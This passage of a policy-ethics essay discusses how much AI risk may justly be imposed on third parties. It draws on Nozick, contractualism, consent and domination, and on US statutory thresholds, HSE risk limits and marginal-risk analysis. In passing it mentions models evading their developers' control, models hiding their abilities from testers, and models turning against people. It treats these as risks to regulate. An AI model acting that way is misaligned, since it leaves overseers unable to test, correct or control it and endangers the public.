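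Part of Nozick's answer concerns fairness. Say you would pay up to $1,000 to use my land, and I would accept anything above $100. If we bargained, we would probably settle somewhere in between. If you use the land first and compensate me afterward, you pay $100 and keep the whole gain. He calls the price we would have negotiated "market compensation", and the best way to find it is to negotiate first. A company that exposes the public to a risk and offers to pay for any damage has skipped that negotiation.

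Nozick also appeals to fear. If you heard that someone might break your arm next month and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would probably spend the month afraid, even if you thought $2,000 was fair compensation. You wouldn't feel the same dread if he might take your car and would cover the whole loss. If assault were legal as long as the attacker compensated the victim, people who were never attacked would also be afraid, and nobody would compensate them. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in prohibiting acts that people would fear even if they were guaranteed full compensation. He adds that some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and that people who intend to pay can't be sure they will be able to afford it.

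A leaked customer list is closer to the missing car, while an attack that shuts down a hospital during surgery is closer to the broken arm, or worse. But fear is an unreliable guide to which AI systems are dangerous, because people may dread a harmless system or grow used to a dangerous one. Nozick partly guards against the first mistake by requiring that an act cross the boundary of someone's rights before the law may forbid it. He leaves open whether people who had grown up with frequent assaults would still fear them, and admits that if they didn't, fear would be a shallow basis for prohibiting assault.

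Nozick also argues that prohibiting a risky activity can create a duty to compensate. In his theory, a dominant protection agency gradually becomes a minimal state, and it may stop outsiders from enforcing their own rights in ways that endanger others. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), it must then compensate the people it stops. Similar reasoning could apply in case B. If the law forbids the researcher to connect a model to the internet, even though he would probably have done no damage, the public may owe him something in return for its added safety, such as the use of a secure test network.

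### A million small risks and one certain death

Contractualists ask what people can justify to one another. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so a crowd can't add up its small complaints. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle that burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's complaint is much stronger than any other single person's, so killing him is wrong.

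Bob's death is certain, but most policies only create risks, and contractualists disagree about how to treat risks. For example, one policy might be certain to kill a particular man, while another gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one under both policies.

Ex ante contractualists weigh each person's complaint by the risk that person faces before the outcome is known. A man who is certain to die has a full-strength complaint. If a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death instead, each has only a millionth of that complaint, and people accept risks of this size all the time. A moderate benefit to others could therefore justify the spread-out risk, but not the certain death.

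Ex post contractualists assess the complaints that people will predictably have after the outcome. If someone is going to die, that person has a full-strength complaint, even though nobody can yet say who it will be. The two policies then look much alike, and a moderate benefit justifies neither.

Endörfer limits the ex post view to foreseeable harm and gives two definitions of it, which he treats as equivalent. Harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people has a chance of roughly 1/*n* of suffering it, or if the chance that at least one person suffers it is close to 1. The definitions give different answers in the case of the million people, because each person's chance is exactly 1/*n* but, if the risks are independent, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies. Endörfer's main example avoids this problem. Ten million people who get no benefit from air travel live under flight paths, and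 each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of injury from falling debris. On average the debris will injure ten of them, and the chance that everyone escapes is about one in 22,000.

The difference is especially important for AI, where one failure could affect everybody at once. Suppose releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of killing all million inhabitants of a city and otherwise does no harm. Each inhabitant's risk and the average number of deaths are the same as before, but it is now almost certain that nobody will die. If "foreseeable" means nearly certain, these deaths aren't foreseeable, and an ex post contractualist may discount them by their improbability. The ex post view is therefore stricter about scattered dangers, such as a flaw that occasionally disables a medical device, but not about a single shared catastrophe. The case for rules against such a catastrophe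 has to be based on the size of each person's risk.

### Fifty cents now or half a million dollars later

The flight-path example also shows what compensation each view requires. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to falling debris, and $500,000 would fully compensate him. One scheme would pay that sum to anyone injured by debris. Another would give each of the ten million people 50 cents in advance, which is $500,000 times the one-in-a-million chance of injury, and nothing more after an injury. Either scheme would cost about $5 million.

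The schemes are worth the same beforehand to anyone who is neutral about risk. If the advance payment rises to a dollar, everyone should prefer the advance payment. Ex ante contractualists therefore cannot explain why Jeb has a claim to anything more once he has lost his arm. Endörfer calls this the "callousness objection".

One reply is that we all have a duty to help badly injured people, whatever we paid them earlier. If that duty requires enough help to replace the $500,000, ex post contractualists can rely on it too, and the main objection to their view, that it forbids air travel, no longer applies. If the duty covers only first aid and a ride to the hospital, Jeb is still far worse off than he needs to be.

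Another reply is that people dislike risk and would insist on payment after an injury. Endörfer answers that a large enough sum in advance, such as $10,000, would change their minds. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion. He argues that many contributors could share the extra cost so that none of them had a strong complaint, but even if 100 million passengers shared it, each would have to pay $1,000. His example is needlessly expensive, because a much smaller sum would probably persuade most people to accept a one-in-a-million risk. The callousness objection therefore survives.

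On the ex post view, enough compensation removes Jeb's objection. The people who would have to give up flying then have the strongest remaining complaint, so air travel becomes permissible. But Endörfer doesn't think compensation can justify every risk. You may not fire a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs and then pay for the damage, because people can object to such treatment however much or little it harms them. Sometimes compensation is so expensive that those who have to pay it could reasonably prefer a ban. And no payment can compensate someone for their own death. If a practice will predictably kill people, and nobody would lose anything comparable by giving it up, Endörfer thinks we shouldn't pursue it. On this view, ambulances may still break traffic rules if more people would die otherwise.

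For AI, this suggests different rules for different harms. If an agent might delete customers' financial records, requiring enough insurance to repair every loss could answer the customers' complaint. Insurance can't do the same for a system that will predictably help some users kill people. A defender of that system would have to show that withholding it would also lead to deaths, for example because doctors use it to diagnose patients.

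### A fair system of risks

The people who benefit from a risky activity are often among those who face the risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson builds on this in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a right not to face risks that others create, and asks what could override it. One answer is a fair exchange, as when two drivers endanger each other on the way to work and both are better off than if nobody drove. Hansson concludes that it is acceptable to expose a person to a risk if and only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A large benefit to society isn't enough if the person at risk gets none of it.

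Hansson's criterion is hard to apply because someone must decide how much belongs to one system. If the system is air travel, Jeb's exposure is unacceptable, because he gains nothing from passenger flights. But he may well gain from modern technology as a whole, which includes the hospital that treats his arm. AI companies can similarly widen the system by promising medicines that will benefit everyone. The criterion is a meaningful limit only if it defines the system fairly narrowly and requires evidence that the benefits will reach the people who bear the risk. If a model published in California helps someone attack a hospital in Kenya, it matters whether the hospital's patients gain anything from such models.

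### Consent and its substitutes

These questions would be easier if the people at risk had agreed. To consent, a person must understand what someone proposes to do, be free to refuse without a serious penalty, and actually agree. Hardly anyone has consented in this sense to the risks that other people's AI systems create. There are several possible substitutes for consent.

Using a product comes closest to agreeing to its risks, but three housemates who share an AI agent can't accept its risks on behalf of a friend whose letters it reads. Someone who uses an AI model every day also hasn't agreed that a stranger may use the same model to attack her bank.

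Living in a place is weaker evidence of consent than explicit agreement. The English philosopher John Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on the ship, even if he was carried aboard asleep and would have to jump into the sea to leave. Moving house lets someone avoid the risk from a nearby airport, but not the risk from an AI model that anyone in the world can download.

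Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were informed and reasonable. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A surgeon who operates on a conscious patient without asking can't excuse himself by saying she would have agreed. Contractualists can accept this because their test is whether we can justify a principle to people, which doesn't require claiming that they actually agreed to it.

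A vote is an actual decision, and voters can refuse. But the majority decides for people who voted the other way, and children and foreigners usually can't vote. A vote can give a policy democratic legitimacy, but people who object to the policy still haven't consented to it.

### The taxi driver and the veto problem

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with an imagined taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the GPT-5 model.

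Häggström sees three main differences between the taxi driver and Altman. The probability is known in the taxi example, but nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are far larger with AI. And the driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked very few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

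The difference in stakes supports Häggström's argument less clearly than he suggests because, as he acknowledges, a widely used model could also bring benefits far greater than saving five minutes. Critics may also deny that GPT-5 carried any appreciable risk of killing everyone. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and no such disaster followed. This doesn't prove that the release was safe, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't prove that the game is safe, but it doesn't support Häggström's view of the risk either.

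His precedent is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, but they also called for further work in their report. We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have caught fire. If the test nevertheless wronged everyone alive, that can only be because the people in charge didn't know this when they went ahead. AI regulators similarly have to decide on the evidence they have.

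Häggström accepts that informed consent, an idea from medicine, fits large engineering projects badly, and despite the taxi example he doesn't conclude that AI companies need it from every individual. If each person may refuse, a single refusal stops any project that affects many people, and technological progress stops too. If refusals don't count, some people face the risk against their will. Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks it would then be wrong to call this informed consent, since individuals have no "right to opt out".

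A universal veto would also favour whatever already exists. Suppose a new model could help hospitals detect blood poisoning earlier. One objector could block it, even though the patients who would die as a result never agreed to that. Someone who disliked AI rules could veto those too. The fact that nobody asked the public is therefore not enough to justify a ban.

Häggström proposes democratic consent in place of an individual veto. Even if AI development goes well, he expects it to disrupt every sector of the labour market and transform society, so he thinks it would be unjust to proceed without collective approval. Such approval would require elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025, he wrote that neither condition held.

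His standard is very demanding, since few policies win approval in an election fought mainly over them. A more realistic standard would be a decision by an elected legislature after open debate. People in other countries would still have no say, and the legislature might decide to leave AI companies alone, which would also be a democratic decision. Häggström cites polls that suggest most people in the West want to slow the race towards superintelligence, but answering a poll is different from choosing a law and accepting its drawbacks.

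Conditions on running or releasing a system can reduce the risk to people who object to it without letting them block its use. For example, a law could require an agent's operator to limit which computers the agent can reach.

### Having power over other people's risks

Even a small risk may be objectionable if someone else has complete control over it. In republican political theory, people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree.

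Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Ethical risk for AI*. They adopt the philosophers Maheshwari and Nyholm's account, in which imposing a risk amounts to domination if the person at risk depends on the decision-maker, has less power, and can't limit or control the decision-maker's ability to impose the risk. For example, passengers in a suburb's self-driving taxis depend on the company, but they chose to ride, and the company is accountable to them. Pedestrians and drivers made no such choice. They can't keep the taxis off their roads except by campaigning for a ban, and only traffic law restricts what the company may do.

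Douglas and colleagues also distinguish who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who faces it. When one party decides and benefits while others face the danger, that party has an incentive to take too many risks, which economists call moral hazard. In case B, the researcher decides and benefits, while the danger falls on the owners of the computers his agent can reach.

This gives third parties a reason to object even to a careful company. Its engineers may keep the risk low this year, but if nothing obliges them to, they can stop next year. Douglas and colleagues suggest that law can prevent domination, and that the decision-maker's own ethical responsibilities, such as duties to reduce risks and explain decisions, can too. Relying on those responsibilities alone seems too optimistic, because a company can ignore a duty that nobody enforces. The definition they use treats power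 as arbitrary unless effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone knows about constrain it from outside. The White House Accord therefore does little to end domination, even if every company keeps its promises, unless public pressure is strong enough to hold the companies to them.

The argument has limits. Your neighbour has some power over you whenever he uses his toaster, but ordinary law already restrains him enough, and the same may be true of the researcher in case A. Officials who can grant or refuse AI licences as they please can also dominate people, so anyone who supports AI rules on this ground should prefer published rules that apply to everyone over case-by-case discretion.

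### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

Domination is a concern mainly if the people who face AI risks aren't the people who control them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, provide some evidence that these groups differ. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, including discrimination, fraud and weapons. In this type of survey, a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

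The experts rated vulnerability and responsibility on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Group | Typical median for vulnerability | Typical median for responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public and others affected by AI | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |

Vulnerability was widespread, with AI users about as vulnerable as the wider public, but high responsibility was concentrated among developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation and medicine have the same pattern. In safety-critical industries like these, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give the responsible parties a reason to protect everyone else, but comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing.

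The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or severe damage to democracy, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of mass death. The study also did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

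There are good reasons not to take the probabilities at face value. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a proven record as forecasters, and research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than the best forecasters do. Some experts nominated themselves, which may have attracted people who were already worried. About 79 per cent came from Europe or North America, so the study is less informative about how people elsewhere would fare.

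Expert judgement is more useful for finding out who is exposed to a risk and who could reduce it than for deciding who ought to bear it. Experts can't consent on the public's behalf, and technical knowledge gives them no special authority over that decision. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility as a combination of the ability to address a risk, causal influence over it and an obligation to act, so a high rating mixes factual and moral judgements. They describe disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical, so better evidence could resolve it, but disagreement about responsibility as largely normative. For example, more data won't settle whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers' AI systems do, because that depends partly on how much weight we give to indirect causes of harm.

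## How much harm or risk is enough to justify a rule

Under premise 3, the risk must be "large enough", and a legislature has to replace that phrase with something a company can check and a court can enforce. It can set a minimum for how bad the harm would be, for how likely it is, or for the two multiplied together. It can also choose something easier to measure, such as the size of a training run, and hope that it rises with the danger.

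### Four kinds of threshold

Under a severity threshold, a rule applies once the possible harm is bad enough, for example more than 50 deaths. This excludes minor harms but ignores how likely the harm is. On its own, the threshold would cover a toaster with a one-in-a-trillion chance of burning down a tower block, but not an AI agent that is quite likely to shut down a hospital and kill 30 patients.

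Under a probability threshold, a rule applies once the chance of harm passes some figure, such as 1 in 10,000 a year. Unless the law specifies which harms count, the rule covers an agent that often deletes a holiday photo but excludes one that has a small chance of poisoning a city's water. The law also needs to specify whether the figure applies to each release or to a company's total risk in a year, because the same limit is much looser when applied to each release.

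Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 1,000 people counts as one expected death, the same as killing one person for certain. This lets a regulator compare very different dangers and ask whether a precaution prevents enough harm to justify its burdens. But the method sets no upper limit on acceptable harm, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any number of expected deaths, and the result is only as reliable as the probability estimate.

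A proxy is a measurable stand-in for danger. The most common one in AI law is the amount of computation used in training. A developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas nobody can calculate the probability of a disaster. But training computation can stay almost the same while the danger to other people differs greatly, as it does across the four cases from the first section. Cases A, B and D involve the same model, and the short fine-tuning run in case C adds almost nothing to the computation.

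### What the American statutes count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, in the copy held by AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

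- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its amended form, repeats this definition and adds that a fall in a company's share value does not count as damage. The Illinois General Assembly chose the same figures. Earlier bills set different thresholds.

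| Text | Harm to people | Damage | Wording on likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | "Unreasonable risk" |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Death or serious injury of 100 or more | At least $1 billion | "Unreasonable risk" |
| California SB 53, earlier version | Death or serious injury of more than 100 | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
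| California SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" |

The legal blog Inside Global Tech gives the SB 1047 figures. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill over concerns that it could stifle innovation (Morgan Lewis, *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation*, 2025). The figure of 100 people in New York comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Mondaq, 2026). The amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's term "catastrophic risk" (Cooley, *New York's Frontier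 AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gave SB 53's earlier figure, also 100, in one analysis and the lower figure in a later one.

New York's amended version lowers the harm threshold from 100 people to 50, but it also drops the earlier version's ban on deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The lower threshold therefore tightens the standard less than it appears to.

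The words "single incident" can also exclude large losses made up of many small ones. If fraudsters used a model to steal $2,000 from each of a million people, the victims would lose $2 billion, but a court might well see a million incidents rather than one. The earlier New York definition had no such limit, but it counted harm that another person inflicted with the model only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the other person's act was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm. The test in the current statutes is only whether the developer's conduct "will materially contribute" to the harm.

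None of these texts gives a probability. The word "material" presumably excludes far-fetched dangers, but lawyers could argue either way about a one-in-a-million chance of an artificial epidemic. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* was no more exact, since it barred release if there was an "unreasonable risk" and left courts to decide what was unreasonable. In practice, the large developers decide how much risk is acceptable in their own safety frameworks.

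### Computation as a stand-in

New York uses the same computing threshold as California, 10^26 operations. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition. It must consider whether developers can know in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A computing threshold does well on all three criteria. But the review's stated aim is to keep the definition at the frontier of AI development, and the most advanced model isn't always the most dangerous one.

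According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the threshold and the revenue test together bring about five to eight companies under the law's main duties. This keeps the burden off small firms, but it also makes the law's omissions important.

Distillation means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one so that it acquires similar abilities. New York's earlier version covered a distilled model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The amended definition omits this clause, so a distilled model can be nearly as capable as the larger one and still fall outside the definition because it took fewer than 10^26 operations.

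The number of weights in a model is a weak proxy for the same reason. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered models with at least tens of billions of weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration studied open-weight models under that order and warned in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that better training methods let smaller models match older ones above that threshold.

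SB 1047 added a cost test. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, to be covered, a model had to have used more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million. As computing got cheaper, this test would have excluded increasingly powerful models unless officials updated it. The bill also covered fine-tuned versions, but only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, which left out case C.

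These faults are tolerable if a rule uses the amount of computation only to decide who has to test a model, and bases what happens next on the test results. They are much harder to defend if the amount of computation alone determines whether someone may run or publish a model.

### Britain's limits on the risk of death

Regulators of other dangerous activities have sometimes put figures on the probability of harm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, did so in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The document divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable ones.

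| Risk | Guideline limit per year | What the limit separates |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 | Tolerable from unacceptable |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Tolerable from unacceptable |
| Death of either | 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable from tolerable |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Tolerable from intolerable |

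The upper limit protects each individual, because HSE would normally rule out an activity above it whatever the benefits. In the tolerable region below the limit, a company must still keep the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, so it has to take further precautions unless they cost far too much for the safety they add.

The 50-death limit comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Engineers estimated the risk to the people living nearby, Parliament discussed it, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable.

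HSE says to interpret the figures with common sense, and that the limits for individuals "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. In agriculture, for example, about 1 in 13,000 workers died at work in 1999/2000. The public's average yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, below even the lowest limit. HSE still took firm action on gas because some landlords were endangering their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks. A low average can hide an unfair risk to a few people. In June 2025, HSE said that it was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

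HSE and California both use a threshold of about 50 people, but only HSE sets a maximum frequency. A legislature could copy HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000 and forbid releases that exceed it, but it would be hard to show that a release had done so. Engineers estimate the danger from a chemical plant partly from long records of leaking valves and failed tanks. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier models, and criminals who attack through a model, unlike valves, change their methods when defences improve. HSE also warns that its 50-death limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam.

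### Voluntary and involuntary risks

HSE's limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers. The American engineer Chauncey Starr found a much larger gap in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the money value of the benefits for several activities. He concluded that, for roughly the same benefit, people accept about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary exposures such as electric power.

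Starr assumed that a society finds the risks it lives with acceptable. But people may put up with a danger because they don't know about it, have no alternative, or have no influence over the company responsible.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's assumption that existing risk levels show what people accept. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members thought most of the current risks were too high, so existing risk levels are a poor guide to what people accept. Their judgements also depended on many things besides whether a risk was voluntary, including how familiar and controllable it seemed. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that people want stricter regulation mainly for hazards they dread.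 The 1978 sample was small and unusual, but the study's objection to Starr's method doesn't depend on who took part.

The distinction still supports a stricter limit on risk to third parties than on risk to people who choose to use an AI system, but it doesn't establish how much stricter. Starr's factor of a thousand would greatly change any AI rule, and the evidence for it is too weak to justify that.

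### Expected deaths and repeated releases

Häggström considers a model whose release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Multiplying the two numbers gives 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

Each individual's risk is one in a million, which HSE would call broadly acceptable if it were an annual risk. A limit for large accidents gives a very different result. IGEM, a British body for gas engineers, published a chart that extends HSE's 50-death limit to other death tolls, with the permitted frequency falling roughly as fast as the toll rises. If that pattern held up to eight billion deaths, the limit would be about 1 in 800 billion a year, and a one-in-a-million risk would exceed it 800,000 times over. The chart should not be extended nearly that far, because its scale ends at about a thousand deaths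 and IGEM notes that it has "no specific provenance". Still, the calculation shows that protecting each person equally well and preventing mass death can require very different limits.

A risk limit that seems strict for one release can also allow a large total risk over many. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI development as a whole, a figure he calls his "Faust parameter". He would accept it because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström asks what would happen if companies treated 2 per cent as acceptable for every new model.

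If each release carries an independent 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of no catastrophe in *n* releases is 0.98 to the power *n*. That chance is 50.3 per cent after 34 releases and 49.3 per cent after 35, when a catastrophe is more likely than not. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2 per cent, the risk from each release could be no more than about 1 in 1,700.

The risks from different models may not be independent. The main danger might be that current training methods eventually produce models that turn against people. If there were a 2 per cent chance that the methods would do this, and no danger otherwise, the total risk would stay at 2 per cent however many models companies released. The real situation could be anywhere between this case and full independence, and later models may be riskier than earlier ones because they can do more.

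A sensible limit therefore covers everything a company does over a set period. HSE's 50-death limit, for example, applies per year to a whole industrial activity, such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location. Even with such a limit, the risks from different companies add up. If eight AI companies each had an independent 1 in 5,000 yearly risk of an accident that killed 50 people, the chance of at least one such accident each year would be about 1 in 625.

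### When nobody knows the probability

Most of these figures are assumptions, which is a serious objection to using them. Nobody can say whether a new model's chance of causing a catastrophe is one in a million, one in fifty, or zero, so a legislature that writes such a number into law may only be making a guess look scientific.

One reply is that a legislature can often decide without estimating the probability of harm. Suppose an audit rule would cost $10 million a year and halve the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack. The rule pays for itself if the chance of an attack without it is above 2 per cent a year. Legislators then need only judge whether the chance is above 2 per cent, which is easier than estimating it. If the attack would also kill people, the rule would be worthwhile at a lower probability.

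Rules can also require good practice without measuring the risk. HSE expects companies to take recognised precautions "irrespective of specific risk estimates". A machine needs a guard over its moving parts even if nobody has calculated how many injuries the guard will prevent. The nearest equivalents for an AI agent are a limit on which computers it can reach and a record of what it does there. This approach works less well for new dangers, because nobody yet knows which precautions work.

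When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they deploy it. An early version of SB 1047 came close to this. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it defined a "positive safety determination" as a finding that a developer could reasonably rule out that a model had a hazardous capability, even allowing for a safety margin and later modifications.

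Häggström's own criticism of safety tests implies that this burden is very hard to meet. He argues that no finite amount of testing can cover every situation a model will face, and that a clever enough model could hide its abilities from its testers. If he is right, even a careful company might be unable to prove that a harmless model is safe. A duty to prove safety would then amount to a ban on frontier models, so its defenders should argue for it as a ban.

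Putting the whole burden of proof on the government, on the other hand, can delay a rule for too long. NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence wasn't sufficient to show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, but warned that evidence for a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released models with dangerous abilities, which is too late if the weights are public.

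It would be fairer to require stronger evidence for more restrictive rules. Officials should need to show only a plausible route to serious harm before requiring a developer to report its test results, partly because the developer holds most of the evidence. They should need much more to forbid publication, such as tests in which the model did something dangerous. HSE already treats a hazard as significant unless experience or an assessment shows that the risk is extremely low, but it has seldom banned an activity outright. One exception is its ban on 2-naphthylamine, a carcinogen whose physical properties make exposure very difficult to control.

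### Tiny chances of vast harm

Other critics accept the probabilities but object to multiplying them by the size of the stakes. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The critics answer that, by this kind of reasoning, we would have to act on any story, however silly, if its stakes were high enough.

Häggström mentions an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10^16 people may live on Earth in the future. If extinction would deprive them all of life, a one-in-a-million chance of it means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the present population. Under Bostrom's estimates for a future spread across other galaxies, even a 10^-30 chance of extinction means an expected loss of trillions of lives. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe,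 and we can't stop crossing streets. He gives serious weight to the figure of 8,000 expected deaths but declines to call the release wrong on that basis alone.

Tiny probabilities can also count against a rule. A rule that delays a model has a tiny chance of delaying a discovery that would have stopped a deadly epidemic. If remote possibilities are enough to justify a rule, they can also justify abolishing it.

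Regulators shouldn't necessarily ignore a risk just because its probability is small. Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises against most new housing near hazardous plants if a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, and looks more closely at anything between 1 and 10 in a million. Few people find this absurd, because the figures are based on knowledge of how such plants fail. Pascal's reasoning is suspect because the probability lacks evidence, and a probability that someone has simply made up for an AI model is suspect for the same reason.

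Häggström doesn't think the real risk is tiny, and puts the current danger "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". Anyone who agrees can set aside the Pascalian worry about acting on tiny probabilities, but the estimate is his personal judgement, and he admits that others can contest it. The case for rules is stronger for smaller disasters. A cyberattack that kills 51 people is bad enough to meet California's definition, and we can use tests and past incidents to help us estimate its likelihood.

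### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do without it. A model that explains how to make a poison adds little risk if the user could have found the same answer in a library. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues brought the idea to the debate about open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Under their framework, an analyst first establishes what the threat is, how large it already is without open models, and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then has to show how much risk open models add, how easily defenders could respond, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

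NTIA used a stricter version in its report. A risk of open-weight models counted as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It is greater than the risk from similar models whose weights are private.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines and smaller AI models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the open-weight models already available.

The last condition makes practical sense, since a ban can't undo earlier releases, but it creates a problem if officials apply it to one release at a time. If ten open-weight models in a row each make a certain attack 10 per cent easier than the one before, each developer can truthfully claim to have added little, but after the tenth release the attack is about 2.6 times as easy as at the start. NTIA partly guards against this by adding that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish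 another one.

California's test is narrower. A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly available in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore excuse its model by pointing to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot, which stops companies from lowering the standard with each release. The exception covers only information, so it wouldn't help the developer of an agent that carries out an attack itself. The early version of SB 1047 went further and counted a capability as hazardous only if it made the harm significantly easier to cause than it would be without the model.

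Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether a rule will achieve anything. A law that denies people help they can get elsewhere burdens honest users and protects nobody. Marginal risk is less useful for deciding whether a danger is acceptable, since a small addition to a large existing risk can still kill people.

### A laboratory trial and a developer's warning

The most direct test of marginal risk has involved biological weapons. In 2024, NTIA wrote that no existing model gave more help with such weapons than the information already on the internet. It added that knowing how to design a weapon may not be the hardest part, because producing the material still takes skill and equipment.

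In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested practical skill by randomly assigning 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks stood in for the process of making a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group without it.

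Those percentages amount to about four and five people. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and with so few successes the trial can't rule out that the models doubled the success rate or halved it. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. Models from mid-2025 probably didn't turn many beginners into competent virologists, though they may have helped a little with some of the tasks.

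Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) states that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's own threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

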